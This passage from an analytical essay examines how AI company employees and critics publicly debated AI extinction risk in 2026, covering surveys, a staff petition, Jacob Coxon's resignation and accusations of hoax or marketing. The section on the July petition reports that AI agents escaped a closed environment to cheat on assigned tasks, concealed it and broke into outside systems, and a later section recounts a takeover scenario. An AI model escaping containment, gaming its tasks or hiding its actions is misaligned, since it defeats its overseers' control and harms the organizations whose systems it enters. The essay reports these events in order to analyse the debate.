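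This also limits what defenders of the safety community can conclude from the figures. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the 2024 survey as evidence that experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as concerned as those inside them. The survey does show that many academics are concerned, which is evidence against the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. Showing that academics are equally concerned would require comparing them with staff at those companies. In 2023 both industry and academic respondents gave medians of at least 5 percent, and the UCL team found little difference between the two groups in how often they named existential risk. But "industry" includes many companies that are not trying to build superhuman AI.

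Confidential answers also don't show whether researchers are hiding their views. A researcher who tells AI Impacts that the risk is 25 percent may often say the same to colleagues, or may never have mentioned it to them. The Movchan survey asked about silence at work, but not about extinction.

The surveys also don't show what researchers think their colleagues believe about extinction risk. In 2016 researchers misjudged how far their colleagues agreed with them about when machines would outperform people, and they may misjudge one another's views on extinction too. One more question would be enough to find out, such as "What percentage of AI researchers do you think would give at least a 10 percent chance?" An average guess of 15 percent in 2024 would have meant that worried researchers were far less alone than they supposed, and an average of 85 percent would have meant the same for the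 skeptics.

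## The public warnings of September 2026 and the reaction to them

There is little survey data on employees of the leading AI companies, but many of them took a public position in the summer and autumn of 2026. More than a thousand signed an appeal for slower development, and dozens later supported a colleague who said that AI could kill everyone. Others in the industry found the warnings vague or funny, and powerful critics called them a hoax, a sales pitch or the product of a cult.

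### The July petition

The appeal followed the Hugging Face hack, which Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* dates to July 21. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the hack alarmed researchers because OpenAI's agents had organized to escape a closed environment so they could cheat on their assigned tasks, and had concealed what they were doing. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had entered outside organizations' systems in three incidents, and Meta reported a similar breach on August 5.

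ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 29, staff at those companies had published an open letter urging the US government to slow AI development so safety and security measures could catch up. Fortune (2026) describes the request more narrowly, as support for tools for "deliberately pacing" development, and counts more than 1,100 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounders of Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* later put the number at roughly 1,400, probably because people kept signing.

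Signing this letter was safer than most kinds of dissent. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that some of the signers' own bosses had signed it and that Sam Altman said he supported pacing. An engineer who worried only about hacking could have signed too. The letter therefore shows that many employees wanted a way to slow down, but it doesn't show how many feared extinction.

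### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He was not well known in the industry for worrying about AI, and a former OpenAI colleague called him a "normal researcher" in a Wall Street Journal profile, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. A friend who thought pretraining could be dangerous for the world had once tried and failed to talk him out of working on it.

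On September 8, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 170 million views within ten days, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Coxon claimed that his colleagues building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people play down their fear in the press.

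If the second claim is true, it describes a mild form of preference falsification, because Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had already given public estimates of the chance of disaster. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, partly supported Coxon, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But Marks did not say there whether senior employees hide their concern. Coxon also qualified his first claim, saying in Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* that many people at OpenAI have not fully internalized the stakes.

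Coxon's sincerity is easier to judge. He told Axios he had left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. The attention could help his career, as Big Technology says of people who denounce AI companies, but he had no idea what he would do next. He gave up a large and fairly certain reward for an uncertain one, which is good evidence that he was afraid but weaker evidence about what his colleagues believed.

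### The colleagues who followed

The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that many employees at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026). By the end of the week, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* listed nine insiders, including Coxon, who had issued warnings within 72 hours.

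People inside the companies treated Coxon's message as old news. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in messages reported by The New York Times, adding that this was a good thing. The Irish Times, which republished the report, says researchers at several companies discussed the posts in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

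On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them. After that weekend, an employee at one of these companies who asked for caution was agreeing with the head of the company, so statements from before September 12 are somewhat better evidence of courage than later ones.

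Later that month, Reuters reported on frominside.ai, a set of video testimonies that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former AI company staff. In the report, which The Standard carried, Neel Nanda of DeepMind estimates at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, a figure he calls "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, says the companies are racing one another "kind of blindfolded". Employees also said that AI labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, an employee could be at a disadvantage for urging caution even at a company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe. Palisade was looking for worried people, so the videos are not evidence of how common the worry is.

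The warnings also differed more than the headlines suggested. The table adds examples from The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* and Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Position | What they said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | Fortune |
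| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | A 70 percent risk, unless there is regulation or a coordinated slowdown | The Week |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least a 10 percent chance that AI leads to extinction | The Standard |
| Paul Christiano | New member of OpenAI's nonprofit board | A "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon | Ghaffary |
| Julie Steele | OpenAI | AI companies need to slow down | The Irish Times |

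Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could agree with Steele's statement. Williams's figure depends on what governments and companies do next. Hubinger's estimate shocked the public, but about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey had given a similar or higher figure. Their figures, however, covered a wider range of outcomes and had no ten-year limit.

### Old fears and new urgency

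Zeteo asked the insiders on its list why they had taken so long to speak out. They may have held the same opinion for years and waited for others to speak first, as in the threshold model. Or the July hack may have changed their minds, in which case they had no fear to hide before then.

Some of the evidence suggests that people had long kept quiet about their concerns. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, told The New York Times that people had avoided speaking too publicly because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". He called the September statements "a bit of a dam break". Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind, who wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, also said his post might get him into more trouble. Zeteo mocked him for it, but expecting trouble does give people a reason not to voice an opinion.

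Other evidence suggests that some people had changed their minds. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. He wrote this a few hours before Coxon's announcement, so he cannot have been following Coxon's example. Nine people told The New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had met after the Hugging Face hack to discuss what to do, and many of those employees agreed that companies were building AI too rapidly. Zeteo's list also includes Alex Turner, by then a former DeepMind researcher, who had dismissed proposals to pause AI in his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*.

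The hack could also have made people more willing to speak without changing what they believed. The idea that AI might escape its developers' control sounds less far-fetched after a model has escaped from a test, so a worried employee would have expected less ridicule. CNN, quoted by Slashdot, gave another reason for speaking then, which was that some staff feared AI would soon do so much of the research that companies would need them less, reducing their bargaining power. Those staff would have had a reason to use their influence before they lost it, even if the danger looked the same to them as it had a year earlier.

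The number of people who had already spoken does not explain the timing well. More than a thousand people had signed the July letter requesting pacing tools, so anyone who was only waiting for company could have spoken in August. Perhaps employees were waiting for someone to talk about death, which the letter's request did not require. The public's response to Coxon may also have reassured them. Nate Soares had argued in 2025 that listeners would take blunt warnings seriously, and Coxon's colleagues could see whether that was true on the first day of his posts.

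The fear of extinction seems mostly to have predated the warnings, though the sense of urgency was often new. Alexander recalls that Christiano had earlier put the chance of doom at 50 percent soon after AI reaches human level, and what Christiano said he "now" believed in September concerned the very near term. Coxon had worried about superintelligence for years but had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Clark's new question was about speed. Measuring how many employees had changed their minds would require answers from the same people before and after July.

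Some people still did not speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that many former colleagues had contacted him since the hack to share their concerns privately.

### The doubters who spoke to the BBC

One of the skeptics who spoke to the BBC was a former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there and could judge him as a colleague. According to Mesazhi, the former employee thought Coxon's fears seemed exaggerated because he offered so little detail or evidence. For example, Coxon had mentioned that AI agents might create and use biological weapons but had not explained how.

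This person spoke anonymously, while Rishub Jain, formerly of DeepMind, and Colin Fraser of Meta gave their names. Mesazhi does not give a reason for the anonymity. The former employee may have feared the scorn of friends who worry about AI, but may equally have wanted to avoid insulting an old colleague in public or to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The anonymity therefore does not establish that the person was hiding skepticism from the safety community.

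The laughter is also hard to interpret, because "lol" can mean either that a claim is absurd or that outsiders have just discovered something everybody at work already knew. Jain attributed the laughter partly to how familiar the warnings were. The Anthropic employee who wrote that everyone there had been saying the same thing made nearly the same observation, but in support of Coxon.

The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, but more detail might not satisfy the doubters, because each added step makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as described. A scenario with six steps, each 70 percent likely once the previous one has happened, has about a 12 percent chance overall. A general warning can be more likely to prove right than any single scenario because it covers many routes to disaster, but it gives skeptics little to check. Naming the abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe,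 and testing for them, would give both sides something concrete to argue about.

Other doubters spoke openly. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had hacked. According to Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, he called the hack a turning point for cybersecurity but rejected the idea of doom and criticized the talk of companies gambling with people's lives. He wanted a wider range of experts in the debate. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has often criticized the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Yann LeCun flatly rejected the claim that AI would kill everyone in three years.

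Jensen Huang of Nvidia went furthest. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026) reports that he dismissed warnings of extinction by 2030 as exaggerated and irresponsible. This is less sweeping than it sounds, because someone who expected dangerous AI in 2040 could also put the chance of extinction by 2030 close to zero. Like LeCun in 2023, Huang compared AI to a jet engine that its makers can test until it is safe, and the July hack weakens his comparison in the same way.

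None of these named doubters worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Perhaps few people there doubted the danger, or those who did kept quiet. Fraser could speak more easily because the head of his company, Mark Zuckerberg, had published a long manifesto in August arguing that people overstate the concerns about AI. A doubter at Anthropic would have had to contradict Amodei, Hubinger and the members of a popular group chat.

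### A setup, a doomsday cult and a hoax

Critics noticed that Coxon had help. According to Gizmodo, he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. He says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community. Researchers at safety nonprofits, some of which have funders connected to effective altruism, quickly spread his statements. AI boosters saw this as a coordinated plot to win global regulations that would favor the biggest companies. Elon Musk called it a "setup", although he also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

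Coxon did have help, but that is weak evidence about whether he meant what he wrote. People who plan to make a serious accusation often consult friends and talk to a newspaper first. A plot would have required Coxon to be willing to lose his equity and colleagues such as Hubinger to agree, even though agreeing might have damaged their own company. The charge of coordination is more convincing as an explanation of why so many people saw the posts so quickly.

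Coxon's background also gave critics material. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later lived in a London building where rationalists and others met to discuss technology and politics. He says he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism. Duncan opened his critical history of the rationalist community with Coxon's resignation. Coxon accepts the critics' label "doomer", telling the Journal that if a doomer is someone who thinks people will die unless they change course, "I'm definitely a doomer."

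Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, revived the cult charge on Fox News on September 16. In remarks quoted by Townhall (2026), he said that effective altruism was the dominant culture of Silicon Valley's AI labs and called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said its followers had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before AI "was a thing", with no basis in technical reality. He contrasted their wish to build a "machine god" with the practical goal of using AI to create jobs and American prosperity.

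Sankar was right that the fear predates today's systems, which gives some reason to suspect that its holders would keep it regardless of the evidence. But the September warnings also relied on recent events, including a hack by AI agents that had escaped their developer's control, and Sankar's history of the belief does not address those events. He also offered no figures to show that effective altruists dominate the labs. Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction was not an unreasonable estimate, did not learn about neural networks from the movement.

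Officials made the dispute partly about national identity. An account linked to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, posted that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. The department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models, and Michael said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Its officials therefore had reasons to attack Anthropic's culture that were unrelated to how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

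President Trump called the warnings "a hoax". He wrote that the only control AI needed was "a strong and smart (High IQ) president", and that the country already had one. Vice President JD Vance argued that companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, and told anyone building Frankenstein to "stop".

These accusations conflict. People behind a hoax or a setup know their story is false, while members of a doomsday cult believe theirs. Coxon's lost equity and the confidential surveys are strong evidence against a hoax, but they are equally consistent with Sankar's account, since cult members also make sacrifices and answer surveys honestly. Neither accusation addresses whether advanced AI could escape human control.

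### Whether the warnings are marketing

The suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger for profit is much older than September. Alexander distinguishes three versions of it in his October reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*:

- **Hype.** A product that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to do office work.
- **Distraction.** Every article about extinction takes space from harms such as plagiarism and water use.
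- **Regulatory capture.** If AI is dangerous, governments may trust it only to a few large companies.

Lennard (2026) makes the second argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She says that presenting the public with a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking it to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives become extremely rich. National Review makes the third, saying that it remains "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation" because Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government entrenched their companies as virtual utilities.

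The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026), in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, suspects that the chief executives' agreement to slow down could work as a cartel among American companies. He cites the journalist Jeff Jarvis, who complains that the media repeat executives' talk of doom without checking it and so divert attention from AI's real harms. Timnit Gebru, also quoted there, compares a model that "goes rogue" to a bridge that falls down, where people ask who built it so weak and whether anyone inspected it, not why it decided to collapse. Her comparison is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for the July hack, but it also supports the fear of extinction, because a weak bridge is dangerous even without intentions.

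Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public strengthened the suspicion. The company intended to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Masayuki Hatta, another writer yomoyomo quotes, points out that listing a risk in a prospectus is part of a company's duty to investors and may protect it in later lawsuits. Anthropic's lawyers might want the warning included whether or not the executives were afraid, so it is poor evidence of either fear or marketing. Hatta thinks the better question is why a company that admits the danger is still building the technology and raising up to $100 billion.

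Alexander answers all three versions with the same arguments, including that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, which cannot show that they are equally worried, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He says that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had worked at Google until he left to warn people. Still, many worried experts have no shares to promote, and anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger needs to explain why these experts are worried.

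Alexander's next argument, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, is stronger. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. He could not have invented this worry to sell shares in 2026. Sankar's complaint that the belief is old therefore supports Alexander's argument.

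A company can still benefit from a belief that its executives have sincerely held for years. Amodei might fear AI and also notice that stricter rules would hinder Anthropic's rivals, which would make him both a Baptist and a bootlegger in the terms of Marc Andreessen's essay. Alexander's history refutes the claim that executives made up the danger, but not the claim that they choose when and how to mention it with their business in mind.

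Alexander also argues that such plots would be incredibly dumb, and the events of September support him. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, demanded that the company delay its public offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Members of Congress called for an emergency response and a pause. Big Technology argues that delays to data centers and share sales could cost the companies far more than frightening publicity would earn them, so if the warnings were marketing, they failed badly. That failure wouldn't prove there was no plan, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

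The employees found the accusation insulting. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance that humanity survives, and promised that the fear was not "galaxy brained marketing", meaning an overly clever sales trick. Zeteo wondered if he and his colleagues would give up their equity once Anthropic's share sale made them rich. Nobody can offer Thomas that trade, so he lost nothing by saying he would take it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence that the fear is sincere, because he lost something by resigning.

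The critics' best argument is the companies' behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the same month that their leaders called for a slower pace, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. The companies usually argue that if one of them stopped alone, it would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overstate this problem and "could just stop unilaterally". Kokotajlo thinks senior people have convinced themselves that they are the good guys. If he is right, they mean their warnings but have self-serving reasons for continuing. That explanation fits the evidence better than a hoax or a purely selfless concern for humanity.

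### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker had doubted scenarios of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026, some of his social media posts annoyed Scott Alexander so much that Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that the dangers of AI are real but suggested that doomerism might be counterproductive.

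One of Pinker's arguments was that people worried about AI treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to people and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Maciej Cegłowski had made a similar objection in 2016.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that his case needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argued, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass humans. He added that Pinker had been predicting since 2019 that AI would not get much smarter than it already was.

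Alexander is right that an AI does not have to be all-knowing to be dangerous. People also depend on observation and experiment for their knowledge, and they still dominate other animals. But a system could surpass people at most tasks and still lack something it needs to overpower them, so his series of models does not by itself lead to catastrophe. The disagreement depends largely on how much slow trial and error in the physical world an AI would need before it could take control. If it needed a lot, people would probably notice and have time to respond.

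Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the dispute on November 23. He opened with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander coauthored, in which a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker noted that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the authors' most likely year when they published the scenario, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the extermination happens in mid-2030, so the end of 2027 will not settle whether the authors were wrong about extinction.

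Pinker titled his first section "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask him on stage after reading out each of his sentences. The joke is effective because the details of "AI 2027" are bizarre, but they count more against that story than against Alexander's estimate, which covers every way AI might kill everyone.

Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. He was objecting to what he saw as personal attacks, which Pinker denied making, and he also answered Pinker's arguments. Even so, the quarrel might worry a skeptic who is less secure than Pinker, a famous professor. A young engineer whose friends all read Alexander's blog could reasonably expect to lose some of their respect by posting carelessly about AI risk.

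### Which employees reach the news

Coxon's message was new mainly to the public, since researchers already discussed it in private. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Gizmodo called Coxon's news "not-at-all breaking". Fortune counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading labs since 2023, and wrote that public support from people such as Hubinger helped set it apart. Coxon rejected the word "whistleblower" because he had revealed no company secrets.

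His story suited the news because it had a date, a personal sacrifice and a frightening quotation. Within two days he had appeared on CNN and given TIME an interview for *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026). An engineer who thinks AI will not kill anyone and goes to work as usual gives reporters no event to cover.

Selection of this kind can distort the picture even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 600 fear extinction and 1,400 do not. If 5 percent of the worried employees and 1 percent of the others each post once about the subject, there will be 30 warnings and 14 expressions of doubt. If reporters then quote 15 of the warnings and two of the doubts, 88 percent of the employees quoted are worried, compared with 30 percent of the company. These figures are invented, but the September coverage does not rule out a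 distortion this large.

Once the warnings were widespread, skepticism became newsworthy too. Reporters covering disagreement among insiders needed skeptics to quote, and a reply of "Haaaaaa" is more quotable than a paragraph about uncertainty. Jain thought experts were much more nuanced than the public debate. Big Technology likewise complained that only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that saying so is marketing. An employee who gives extinction a 2 percent chance and thinks mostly about hackers holds neither opinion and would have trouble interesting a reporter.

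In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thinks journalists should trust insiders less. He says most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Employees have money and friendships at stake, but they also see new systems before anyone else does. Ball's rule would also exclude Fraser and the former OpenAI employee who found Coxon's fears exaggerated.

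Reporters can reduce the problem without ignoring insiders. The New York Times article reported that a dozen employees had described the private discussions and that six had said some workers were urging executives to pause. Those numbers are small, but they show readers how much support each claim has.
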